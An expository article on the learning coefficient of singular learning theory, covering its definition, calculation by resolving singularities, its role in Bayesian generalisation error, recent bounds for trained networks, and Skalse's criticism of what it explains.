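# Learning coefficients of neural networks as a measure of model complexity

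## What a learning coefficient measures

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex a statistical model is. λ is smaller, and the model simpler, when more of the model's parameter space fits the truth nearly as well as the best parameters do. In classical statistical models, λ equals half the number of parameters. In neural networks it can be far smaller, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function, or almost the same one.

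Sumio Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001). His textbook *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) built a general theory on it, called singular learning theory. Algebraic geometers already knew the same number as the real log canonical threshold. Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to a single trained network and proposed a way to estimate it by sampling.

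### Loss, prior and posterior

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of d real parameters. In a neural network, w is the list of all the weights. Data points X₁, …, Xₙ come independently from a true distribution q(x), which in practice nobody knows. The log loss of w on the data is

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(Xᵢ|w),

and L(w) is its average over fresh data. Cross-entropy and squared error, the usual training losses, are both of this kind. L(w) is the sum of a constant, the entropy of q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

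K(w) = ∫ q(x) · log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx,

which is zero when p(x|w) reproduces q and positive otherwise. If some w does reproduce q, the truth is realisable. If none does, one subtracts the smallest value of K, so that the best parameters again have K = 0. Only this excess loss matters for what follows.

Bayesian statistics uses a probability distribution over the parameters w instead of a single value. The posterior is the prior density φ(w) times exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), the probability of the data under w, divided by the integral of this product. The integral is the marginal likelihood, the total probability of the data under the model, and its negative logarithm is the free energy F. A low free energy means that the model, including its prior, predicted the data well.

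Two matrices describe the effect of a small change in w. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of L, which give the curvature of the loss. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the distribution p(x|w) changes. The two matrices are equal at a parameter where p(x|w) is the true distribution.

### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, so moving in any direction in parameter space changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. Any other model is singular.

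The smallest example that resembles a neural network has two weights in a row: y = w₁·w₂·x + noise. Predictions depend only on the product of the weights, so doubling w₁ and halving w₂ changes nothing. Up to a constant, the Fisher information matrix has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries w₁w₂, so its determinant is w₁²w₂² − (w₁w₂)² = 0 at every point. If the true slope is 1, the best parameters form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. If the true slope is 0, K is proportional to w₁²w₂², and the best parameters are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. At the origin the Hessian is zero, so no quadratic bowl approximates the loss there.

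Layered networks contain such products throughout, because a signal is multiplied by one weight on its way into a hidden unit and by another on its way out. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) lists mixtures of normal distributions, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models as singular models alongside neural networks, and says that a model built to extract hidden structure naturally becomes singular.

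### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose excess loss K(w) is at most ε. As the tolerance ε goes to zero, the volume shrinks according to the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the integer m, between 1 and d, is the multiplicity. The law holds whenever K is analytic (equal to a convergent power series near each point), and λ is then a positive rational number. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, names measuring this volume near singularities as one of the two mathematical obstacles that had slowed progress in the subject. If the prior is not uniform, we weight the volume by it. A smooth prior that is positive at the best parameters changes c but not λ or m.

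For the two-parameter loss K = w₁² + w₂², the set where K ≤ ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. This is the regular case, where λ is half the parameter count d, but λ can depart from d/2 in other cases.

For K = w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the condition K ≤ ε becomes |w₁| ≤ √ε / w₂². In one quadrant, every w₁ qualifies as long as w₂ is below ε^(1/4), which contributes an area of ε^(1/4). Beyond that point the permitted range of w₁ narrows, and the integral of √ε / w₂² from ε^(1/4) to 1 contributes ε^(1/4) − √ε. Over four quadrants,

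V(ε) = 8·ε^(1/4) − 4·ε^(1/2).

For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the near-optimal set of w₁²w₂⁴ has an area of 0.76, almost a fifth of the square.

The product model with true slope 0 lies between the two. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses this model's loss, w₁²w₂², as a first example of a multiplicity above 1. On the same square, the area where the loss is below ε is 4·√ε + 2·√ε·log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because the two axes, where the loss is zero, cross.

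Lau and colleagues interpret λ in bits. Singling out a fraction f of a space takes −log₂ f bits, so half takes one bit and a quarter takes two. If m = 1, halving ε shrinks V(ε) by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying the near-optimal set takes λ more bits. That is one more bit for the disc and a quarter of a bit for w₁²w₂⁴. Each halving adds half a bit per parameter in a regular model and less in a singular one. A multiplicity above 1 adds a correction to these figures that approaches zero as ε shrinks.

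### From volume to free energy

The same exponent governs how the free energy grows with the amount of data. After n observations, a parameter with excess loss K has lost a factor of about exp(−n·K) against the best ones, so only parameters with K below roughly 1/n still carry weight. Their share of the prior is about V(1/n), which is c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm and adding the loss of the best parameter w₀ itself gives the expansion that Watanabe proved:

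F = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + Rₙ,

where Rₙ is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

This argument is only a sketch. It treats the loss on the data as if it were the loss on the whole population, and the random difference between them is hard to control near a singularity. The theorem therefore requires, besides analyticity, that the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio not exceed a constant multiple of its mean near the best parameters. This condition always holds if the truth is realisable, but it may fail if the truth is unrealisable and the model is singular. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data.

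In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the log log term drops out and leaves n·Lₙ + (d/2)·log n. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz derived in 1978 and statisticians still use to choose between models. The BIC evaluates Lₙ at the parameter that fits the sample best rather than at w₀, but in a regular model this changes the total only by an amount that does not grow with n. In a singular model λ takes the place of d/2, and the BIC penalty is too large. With a million data points, log n is about 13.8. The BIC penalty is therefore 13.8 for any two-parameter model, but the correct penalty for a model with the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is only a quarter of that, about 3.5. The difference corresponds to a factor of about 30,000 in marginal likelihood, ignoring constants. Watanabe proved that λ also determines the leading term of the average error of Bayesian prediction, which is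 the main reason to regard it as more than a geometric quantity.

### Reading λ from a resolved loss

The integral for w₁²w₂⁴ was easy because the loss is a product of powers. The loss of a realistic model is a tangled power series whose minima cross, touch and form cusps. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, from 1964, provides a way round this. For any analytic K ≥ 0 there is a change of coordinates w = g(u), in finitely many pieces, that turns the loss in each piece into

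K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · … , with one factor for each of the d coordinates.

A change of coordinates also stretches and squeezes volumes, by a factor equal to the Jacobian determinant |g′(u)|. The same g makes the prior times this factor a product of powers |u₁|^h₁ · |u₂|^h₂ · … , multiplied by a positive function that does not affect the exponents. From there the calculation is mechanical:

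1. In each piece, note the exponents kⱼ of the loss and hⱼ of the volume factor.
2. For every coordinate with kⱼ > 0, compute (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ).
3. The smallest of these ratios, over all coordinates and all pieces, is λ.
4. The largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum together in one piece is m.

The case of a single coordinate shows why the rule works. The condition u^(2k) ≤ ε means |u| ≤ ε^(1/(2k)), and the integral of |u|^h over that interval is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several coordinates, the term with the smallest exponent dominates the volume because it shrinks most slowly. Ties for the smallest exponent produce the powers of the logarithm.

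The loss w₁²w₂⁴ needs no change of coordinates, so h₁ = h₂ = 0. Its exponents are k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, and its ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 with m = 1, which agrees with the integral. For w₁²w₂² both ratios are 1/2, so m = 2. The bowl w₁² + w₂² is a sum, so it does need a change of coordinates. Setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²·(1 + u₂²), where the factor in brackets is always positive and doesn't affect the exponents. The Jacobian determinant is |u₁|, so k₁ = 1, h₁ = 1, and the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Leaving out the Jacobian would give the wrong ratio, 1/2. A second piece, with the two weights exchanged, covers the remaining directions and also gives 1, so λ = 1.

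*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) writes the resolved loss with exponents kⱼ instead of 2kⱼ, so its ratio is (hⱼ + 1)/kⱼ, and the resulting number is the same. The paper also stresses that finding a resolution explicitly is notoriously difficult, even though Hironaka's theorem guarantees that one exists. This is why mathematicians know λ exactly for so few models.

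An equivalent definition avoids coordinates. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, describes it through the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z · φ(w) dw,

which converges when the real part of z is positive and extends from there to the whole complex plane, except for poles on the negative real axis. The largest pole lies at −λ, and its order is m. For w₁²w₂⁴ on the square, with φ = 1 for simplicity, the integral is 4/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). Its poles are −1/2 and −1/4, and the larger is −1/4. For w₁²w₂² the integral is 4/(2z + 1)², with a double pole at −1/2.

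### Global and local coefficients

The global learning coefficient is derived from the volume of near-optimal parameters in the whole parameter space. The local learning coefficient at a minimum P uses only the near-optimal parameters inside a small ball around P, where no point has a lower loss than P. P need not be a global minimum.

The local learning coefficient can differ between points in the same model. Near (0, 1/2), the factor w₂⁴ in w₁²w₂⁴ is almost constant, so the loss behaves like a multiple of w₁² and the local coefficient is 1/2. Near (1/2, 0), the loss behaves like a multiple of w₂⁴ and the local coefficient is 1/4, as it is at the origin. The global coefficient is the smallest local value among the global minima, here 1/4, because the volumes around the minima add up and the part that shrinks most slowly soon outweighs the rest. A local coefficient measured at a global minimum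 is therefore at least as large as the global one. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compare local estimates at randomly chosen minima with a theoretical global value. They expect the two to be close but say that they do not know this for certain.

The ball has to be small for the same reason. A ball of radius 0.6 around (0, 1/2) contains the origin, so the volume of the low-loss region inside it follows the exponent 1/4 instead of 1/2.

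The posterior feels these differences even between parameters that fit perfectly. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, a paper in economic theory, imagines a worker who explains a poor career by ability a and circumstances b, with the loss

K = ½·a²·[(b − s)² + (a − b)²]

for a constant s between 0 and 1. Two kinds of explanation fit the data exactly: zero ability with any circumstances at all, which is the whole line a = 0, and the single point a = b = s, where bad circumstances exactly cancel real ability. The near-optimal set around the line is a strip of width proportional to √ε, so its local coefficient is 1/2. Around the point it is a disc, with local coefficient 1. After n observations, the posterior odds of the line against the point have grown roughly like √n, a factor of the order of 100 at n = 10,000. The worker ends up blaming ability, although the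 data never favoured that explanation.

### Why λ is at most d/2, and why flat directions do not determine it

A regular model with d parameters has a learning coefficient of d/2, the largest possible for that number of parameters. The gradient of K is zero at a minimum in the interior of the parameter space, so near the minimum K(w) ≤ C·r², where r is the distance from the minimum and C is a constant. The set where K ≤ ε therefore contains a ball of radius √(ε/C), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The volume of the set cannot shrink faster than the volume of this ball as ε decreases, so λ ≤ d/2. If the Hessian is degenerate at one of the best parameters, λ is strictly less than d/2.

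Both statements assume a prior that is positive at the best parameters. Watanabe points out that Jeffreys' prior, a standard "uninformative" choice proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, is an exception. It is zero at the singularities, and a singular model with this prior has λ ≥ d/2. Not every kind of redundancy lowers λ, either. If a model's only redundancy is a pair of mirror-image minima, each with a positive definite Hessian, the volume doubles but the exponent remains d/2.

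When the loss grows quadratically in every direction that is not flat, the learning coefficient is the number of parameters minus the number of flat directions, all divided by two. Otherwise this formula fails, as a few two-parameter losses show.

| Loss near the origin | Best parameters | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a point | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | a line | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | a point | 1/2 | 1 |
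| w₁²w₂² | two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | two crossing lines | 1/4 | 1 |

The loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has no flat direction at all, yet it has the same coefficient as w₁², which has one. Jin proves a formula that separates the two influences. Suppose that a set of best parameters imposes c independent restrictions, and that violating restriction number i by a small amount t raises the loss in proportion to t^(2ρᵢ), with the contributions adding up. Then the local coefficient is

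λ = ½ · (1/ρ₁ + 1/ρ₂ + … + 1/ρ_c).

Quadratic growth means ρ = 1 and gives c/2, the naive count. Quartic growth means ρ = 2 and halves that restriction's contribution. The number of zero eigenvalues of the Hessian does not determine the coefficient either. With a single parameter, the functions w⁴ and w⁶ both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6.

### What a change of parameters does to λ

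A useful measure of complexity should not depend on the choice of coordinates for the network's parameters, as many measures of "flatness" based on the Hessian do. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into the unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten therefore changes the Hessian, even though the network still computes the same function.

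λ survives such changes. Lau and colleagues prove this for any local change of variables that is smooth and has a smooth inverse. The Jacobian determinant of such a map lies between two positive constants near the minimum. The volume of near-optimal parameters in the new coordinates therefore lies between two constant multiples of the old volume, and constant factors affect neither λ nor m. The volume at a fixed ε does change. Only the law of its shrinking is invariant.

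A reparametrization can change the learning coefficient λ if its inverse is not smooth. For example, K = w² has λ = 1/2. Substituting w = v³, whose inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero, turns the loss into v⁶. With a uniform prior on v, this is a different model with λ = 1/6. Carrying over the original prior on w instead adds the Jacobian factor 3v², which gives λ = (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2 again.

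Invariance also makes λ easier to calculate. In the 2012 paper, Watanabe resolves the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ of a small neural network with three weights. Using four coordinate pieces, he finds λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three parameters. A shorter calculation replaces c with c′ = ab + c, a smooth change with a smooth inverse. The loss is then c′² + a²b⁴, a sum of two losses in separate parameters. The coefficients of such losses add because the integral of exp(−n·K) splits into a product. Here c′² contributes 1/2 and the familiar a²b⁴ contributes 1/4.

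What λ does depend on is the pairing of model and truth. To make this plain, and partly in answer to a critique by Skalse, Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1,

f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x),

in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. If the truth is f₁, the minimum lies at w = 1, the loss grows quadratically around it, and λ = 1/2. If the truth is f₂, the minimum lies at w = 0, the loss grows like w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. By any ordinary standard the identity is the simpler function, but in this model the random table has a coefficient eight times smaller. A low λ thus means that a function is cheap for a particular model to represent, which is not the same as being simple. Lau and colleagues consider their example contrived, since the weights of a real network do more than blend two ready-made functions, and they leave open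 whether the coefficients of real networks track the complexity of the task itself.

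## What is proved about generalisation, and what is not

Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner with a low learning coefficient predicts accurately given enough data, and also proved the exact rate at which the error falls. No comparable theorem exists for a single network found by gradient descent, and the closest results are much weaker.

### The λ/n theorem

A Bayesian learner predicts with the average of p(x|w) over the posterior, called the Bayes predictive distribution. The Bayes generalisation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and this average, which is the excess loss on fresh data. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) shows that if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the expected error with n observations is λ/n to leading order.

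The free energy makes this plausible. The predictive distribution gives the next data point a probability equal to the marginal likelihood of n + 1 points divided by that of the first n, so the log loss on that point is the increase in free energy from n to n + 1 observations. The free energy contains the term λ·log n, which increases by about λ/n when one observation is added. This is not a proof, because the random remainder in the free energy stays bounded but could still change by more than 1/n at a single step. Watanabe proves the result by deriving the limiting behaviour of the posterior in resolved coordinates.

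The regression model y = w₁w₂²x + noise, with a true slope of 0, has a loss proportional to w₁²w₂⁴. Its λ is therefore 1/4, and its expected error after 1,000 observations is about 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025. A regular model with two parameters has an expected error of d/(2n) = 0.001 after the same number of observations, and would need 4,000 to reach 0.00025.

The multiplicity m matters less than λ, but its effect shrinks slowly as n grows. The same subtraction, applied to the log log term, suggests that the error is smaller than λ/n by about (m − 1)/(n·log n). For y = w₁w₂x with a true slope of 0, where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, this correction lowers the estimated error from 0.0005 to about 0.00036 at n = 1,000. At n = 1,000,000 it is still 14 per cent of the leading term, λ/n.

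Simulations in the 2007 paper tested the approximation on four models of increasing size. The theory predicts errors of 0.027, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.034. Watanabe measured average errors of 0.0284, 0.0308, 0.0330 and 0.0350, which are 3 to 5 per cent higher. The standard deviations were about a quarter of the averages, so λ/n predicts the average error over many data sets well, but is only a rough guide to the error on any single data set.

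A sharper relation holds for a single data set. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each data point from all the others and averages the losses. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) proves that the cross-validation error and the generalisation error add up to 2λ/n, with no random fluctuation of order 1/n. If chance makes the cross-validation error 0.0001 higher than λ/n, the generalisation error on that data set is 0.0001 lower than λ/n.

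### What the theorem requires

The data points must be independent draws from one distribution. The parameter set must be closed and bounded, with a boundary described by analytic functions, and the log-likelihood ratio must be analytic in w. A smooth prior is not sufficient. Watanabe points out that if the prior vanishes like exp(−1/‖w‖²) at the only true parameter, the errors may not fall in proportion to 1/n. This function is smooth, but near zero it is smaller than any power of ‖w‖, so the rule for reading λ from exponents cannot be applied.

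The 2007 theorem also assumes a realisable truth. The 2010 paper extends the results to unrealisable truths that satisfy the variance condition already needed for the free energy, which Watanabe calls relatively finite variance. Among other things, this condition requires all the best parameters to give the same distribution. For example, suppose a model of a coin allows only probabilities of heads up to 0.4 or from 0.6 upwards. If the coin is fair, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good but give different distributions, so the theorem does not cover this case. After any number of tosses, the posterior favours the upper range if there have been more heads and the lower range if there have been more tails. Watanabe warns that when the condition fails, the errors may not follow the formulas.

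Finally, n must go to infinity while the model stays fixed. How large n has to be for the formula to be accurate depends on the model. The loss w⁴ + 0.001·w² has λ = 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But the quartic term dominates wherever the loss is above about 0.000002, so the model behaves as if λ were 1/4 until n is of the order of a million. The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formula holds in the limit, but argues that the error at finite n may be very large for networks with many parameters, and that the limit describes only exact singularities.

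### Gibbs prediction, training error and maximum likelihood

A trained network predicts with one parameter vector rather than averaging over many. The Bayesian procedure most like it is Gibbs prediction, which predicts with a single parameter vector drawn from the posterior. Its error involves a second number, the singular fluctuation ν. Watanabe defines ν using the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w), which measures how much the fit to data point i varies between posterior draws. The sum of these variances over all n data points is the functional variance, and in ordinary Bayesian inference its expected value approaches 2ν.

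The 2007 paper expresses four errors in terms of λ and ν. It also covers learners that raise the likelihood to a power β, called the inverse temperature, where β = 1 is ordinary Bayesian inference. The table shows each expected error multiplied by n. Training errors are measured relative to the loss of the true distribution on the same data, so a negative value means the learner has fitted some of the noise.

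| Expected error × n | any β | β = 1 | regular, d = 2, β = 1 | y = w₁w₂²x, true slope 0, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, fresh data | (λ − ν)/β + ν | λ | 1 | 0.25 |
| Bayes, training data | (λ − ν)/β − ν | λ − 2ν | −1 | −0.45 |
| Gibbs, fresh data | λ/β + ν | λ + ν | 2 | 0.60 |
| Gibbs, training data | λ/β − ν | λ − ν | 0 | −0.10 |

ν and λ both equal d/2 in a regular model but generally differ in a singular one. The last column uses ν ≈ 0.35, computed by numerical integration for this model, whose λ is 0.25. With these values, a single draw from the posterior has more than twice the error of the posterior average.

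The gap between the error on fresh data and the error on training data is 2ν/n at every temperature, for both Bayes and Gibbs prediction. For a given n, this gap depends only on ν, while λ sets the level of the Bayes error on fresh data. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) provides a way to estimate the gap without knowing the true distribution or λ. It adds the functional variance, divided by n, to the Bayes training loss, and the expected value of the sum matches the expected loss on fresh data up to terms smaller than 1/n.

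Maximum likelihood picks the parameter that fits the training data best, and formally corresponds to β = ∞. In a regular model its error matches the Bayes error to leading order, since the Bayes error is d/(2n) at every β. In a singular model the two can differ greatly. In y = w₁w₂²x, maximum likelihood gives the ordinary regression slope, whose expected error is 1/(2n). When the true slope is zero, this is twice the Bayes error, because a uniform prior on the two weights puts much of its mass on products w₁w₂² close to zero. With a true slope of 1, the learning coefficient is 1/2 and the Bayesian learner has no advantage.

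Watanabe adds that in singular models the maximum likelihood estimate often diverges, and that when it does not, the generalisation error can be very large. The 2007 paper gives the example of fitting the curve y = a·sin(bx) when the true amplitude is 0 and the frequency b has no limit. A higher frequency can always bring the curve closer to the noisy data points, so no best-fitting parameter exists.

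### From the posterior to one trained network

None of these results automatically applies to a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters that learns to recognise handwritten digits from 50,000 images. For a regular model of this size, d/(2n) would be 5. Guessing at random among ten digits gives a loss of only log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the classical formula is useless here. If λ were 1,000, λ/n would be a sensible 0.02, but the theorem does not justify this calculation either. It describes the limit for a fixed model as n grows, and nothing guarantees that the volume law already holds at a tolerance of 1/50,000.

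Results proved for Bayesian learning may not hold for SGD. SGD returns one parameter, so the Gibbs error would be the natural comparison, but only if SGD selected parameters with roughly the same probabilities as the posterior. It might instead stop at a minimum whose local coefficient is far above the global one. Lau and colleagues note that the coefficient's role in determining what a model tends to learn is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it extends to SGD. Skalse does not press this point, because Skalse thinks experiments suggest that gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. A commenter on the post disagreed and thought the distinction much more important than many people realise. In an image classifier, training settings that gave higher test accuracy also gave lower estimated coefficients, but this correlation does not prove that the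 Bayesian results apply to SGD.

### Bounds without a posterior

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, ask what a local learning coefficient implies when there is no posterior at all. Their first result concerns the rank of the Hessian, the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards at a minimum. Other researchers had already used this rank as an effective number of parameters. At any local minimum of an analytic population loss, Muta and Imaizumi prove that

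rank of the Hessian ≤ 2λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient at that minimum. Their proof relies on the splitting lemma from singularity theory and goes as follows:

1. Let r be the rank and subtract the minimum value from the loss. The splitting lemma provides a smooth and smoothly invertible change of coordinates near the minimum that turns the loss into u₁² + … + uᵣ² + S(v). The remainder S is never negative, depends only on the other d − r coordinates v, and has a Hessian of zero at the minimum.
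2. Such a change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged.
3. Leaving out S can only lower the loss. The near-optimal set then grows or stays the same at every tolerance, so λ falls or stays the same.
4. What remains, u₁² + … + uᵣ², has the coefficient r/2. The original λ is therefore at least r/2.

The three-weight network from Watanabe's 2012 paper, whose transformed loss is c′² + a²b⁴, illustrates the lemma. The square c′² has rank 1, and a²b⁴ is the remainder. Since λ = 3/4, 2λ is 1.5, which is greater than the rank.

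How tight the bound is depends entirely on the remainder. For w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, the remainder is the whole loss. The Hessian is zero, so its rank is 0 and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ λ, which holds for any positive λ. At (0, 1/2) in the same model, the Hessian has rank 1 and λ = 1/2, so the two sides are equal.

The splitting lemma also gives an upper bound on λ. Because S is never negative and has no quadratic terms, it cannot have cubic terms either, so it grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance, which gives λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4. For a network with a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 1,000, λ could lie anywhere between 500 and about 250,000, so the rank alone leaves λ almost undetermined.

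Muta and Imaizumi checked the inequality on small linear networks with known coefficients, where it held at every parameter they tried. In one network, three parameters that compute the same function had 2λ values of 14, 21 and 14. For small nonlinear networks with three inputs and a target function of zero, they had to estimate λ by sampling. With GELU, a smooth activation function, the estimated 2λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. With ReLU, which has a kink at zero and so violates the assumption of analyticity, the results did not clearly support the bound. The theorem does not guarantee the bound for an estimated λ, which may be too low.

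Their second result bounds a covering number, a standard tool for proving that training loss is close to loss on fresh data. Consider all parameters within a distance δ of a global minimum of the population loss. Each of them assigns a loss to every possible data point. The covering number at scale τ is the smallest number of these loss functions, or of representatives like them, such that every other one differs from some representative by at most τ. A small covering number means that the neighbourhood contains few really different predictors. Muta and Imaizumi prove that it is at most

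(1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ), for τ > ρ = C·δ²,

where L and C are constants. The truth has to be realisable, and the loss must satisfy a condition on its gradients that the negative log-likelihood always meets. The number of parameters does not appear in the exponent, unlike in classical bounds of this kind.

The bound covers only scales above ρ, which is fixed once the neighbourhood is chosen. For y = w₁w₂²x, every parameter within 0.1 of the origin has a slope smaller than 0.0004, so at coarse scales all these models are practically the same predictor. The value λ = 1/4 describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance approaches zero, a range the bound does not cover. The proof confirms this, since it first derives the bound with the Hessian rank r as the exponent and only then replaces r with the larger number 2λ. For this model r = 0, so a single representative suffices above ρ, and the bound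 with λ is weaker than the one with the rank.

From the covering number Muta and Imaizumi derive a bound for any learned parameter in the neighbourhood, whatever algorithm found it. With high probability,

population loss ≤ training loss + 96·√(2λLB/n) + C′·δ² + η,

where B is the largest loss that can occur in the neighbourhood, C′ is another constant and η is a margin that determines the probability. With λ = 1/4, n = 1,000 and both L and B set to 1 for illustration, the square-root term is about 2.1. That is more than the largest possible loss, so the bound is empty at this n. By comparison, the Bayes error for the same λ is 0.00025. The square-root term also falls only as 1/√n, and C′·δ² does not fall with n at all.

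The main restriction is that the learned parameter must already be close to one that is optimal on the whole population, which excludes networks that have memorised their training data. The theorem therefore assumes much of what a theory of generalisation would have to explain. Still, it is the first proof without Bayesian assumptions that the local learning coefficient bounds a conventional measure of complexity.

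### Skalse's criticism

Even a perfect theorem for SGD would not explain λ, and Skalse's criticism starts from this gap. A network that recognises digits can also fit images with randomly assigned labels, so it can express many functions that match the training data but generalise badly. An explanation of generalisation must show why training rarely ends at one of these functions.

According to Skalse, writings on singular learning theory explain generalisation in two steps: with enough data the posterior concentrates where λ is low, and a low λ means that the function is simple. Watanabe's theorems support the first step, but the second is an assumption about the particular model. Without that assumption, a preference for low λ does not explain a preference for simplicity. In Skalse's view, the theory guarantees only good prediction relative to the prior implicit in the model's parametrisation.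 For example, the parametrisation of the regression y = w₁w₂²x favours slopes near zero, so the learner does better than ordinary regression only if the true slope is near zero.

Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 parameters, in which the coefficient of xᵏ is a product of k + 1 parameters. The only data point is (1, 1). The constant function 1 seems the most sensible guess, but Skalse claims that a more complicated polynomial has the lowest λ. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-authored Lau, replied that he was not sure which solution had the lower λ.

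The example does not work. If the inputs vary enough to tell different quartics apart, the loss near a given quartic grows like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients, each of which has its own parameters. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its target value is zero or not, so λ = 5/2 for every quartic. Only the multiplicity m differs, because a product of several parameters with a target of zero adds powers of the logarithm. This gives m = 11 for the constant function and m = 7 for x⁴, so the constant has the larger share of the parameter space at small tolerances, which is the opposite of what Skalse intended.

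The w⁸ model of Lau and colleagues illustrates the same point without this flaw. It blends the identity f₁ with a random lookup table f₂, and λ is 1/2 if the true function is f₁ but only 1/16 if it is f₂. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ differ by 1 in mean square and that w is uniform between 0 and 1. Then 56 per cent of the values of w reproduce the random table to within a mean squared error of 0.0001, but only 0.13 per cent reproduce the identity that closely. By the λ/n theorem, a Bayesian learner with this model also has an eighth as much error when learning the table as when learning the identity.

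Skalse goes further and says that singular learning theory abstracts away from both the prior and the map from parameters to functions, so it cannot explain generalisation at all. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, objects that λ depends on the truth, the prior and this same map, and that λ/n is a satisfying answer about Bayesian generalisation. Foré's correction is right, but it does not answer the main criticism, because the general theorem takes λ as given and only an analysis of a particular network can show whether λ is small for that network and task.

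In the discussion under Skalse's post, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than classical theory allows can generalise at all. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from open problems such as finite data and the difference between SGD and the posterior. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. The theory only reduces this to the question of why the minimum loss, λ and ν are all low for such networks and data. Skalse agreed with this description and called the reduction relevant and non-trivial.

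They still disagree about what to study. Skalse favours studying the map from parameters to functions directly, because experiments suggest that randomly chosen weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. The quantity of interest is then the share of parameter space that produces a given function, while λ measures how fast that share shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In the w⁸ model, both measures favour the random table, so Skalse's account also depends on real networks favouring simple functions, which has to be established separately.

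### Complexity for a model and complexity of a task

Lau and colleagues accept Skalse's point and reply that λ measures complexity only relative to a given model. They contrast it with Kolmogorov complexity, which is a property of the task and almost independent of the model. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, so it is high for a random table, which no program much shorter than the table can reproduce.

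They conjecture that the two kinds of complexity may still go together in real networks, because the weights of a real network resemble the source code of a program. If the resemblance is close enough, λ might depend little on the choice of network, at least within some broad class. Skalse also thinks that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but holds that this needs an argument from outside the theory. Nobody has proved the conjecture, although compression experiments on language models are relevant to it.

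In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study the link in a setting where the parameters really are source code. They start from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs any program written on its description tape. They replace every entry on the tape with a probability distribution over possible entries, so that the machine sometimes misreads its program. Ordinary programs then become points in a continuous parameter space. For a task specified by examples of inputs and correct outputs, the programs that solve it are minima of an analytic loss, and each has a local learning coefficient.

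The shape of the loss near such a program depends on which misreadings change its output. For each tape entry i and input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways a single misreading of entry i changes the output. Murfet and Troiani replace the loss by a polynomial with the same geometry and show that its second derivative in the directions i and j is twice the average of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x) over the inputs. The Hessian, the matrix of these second derivatives, is therefore invertible only if every entry of the program influences the output in an independent way. They argue that typical programs are far from meeting this condition.

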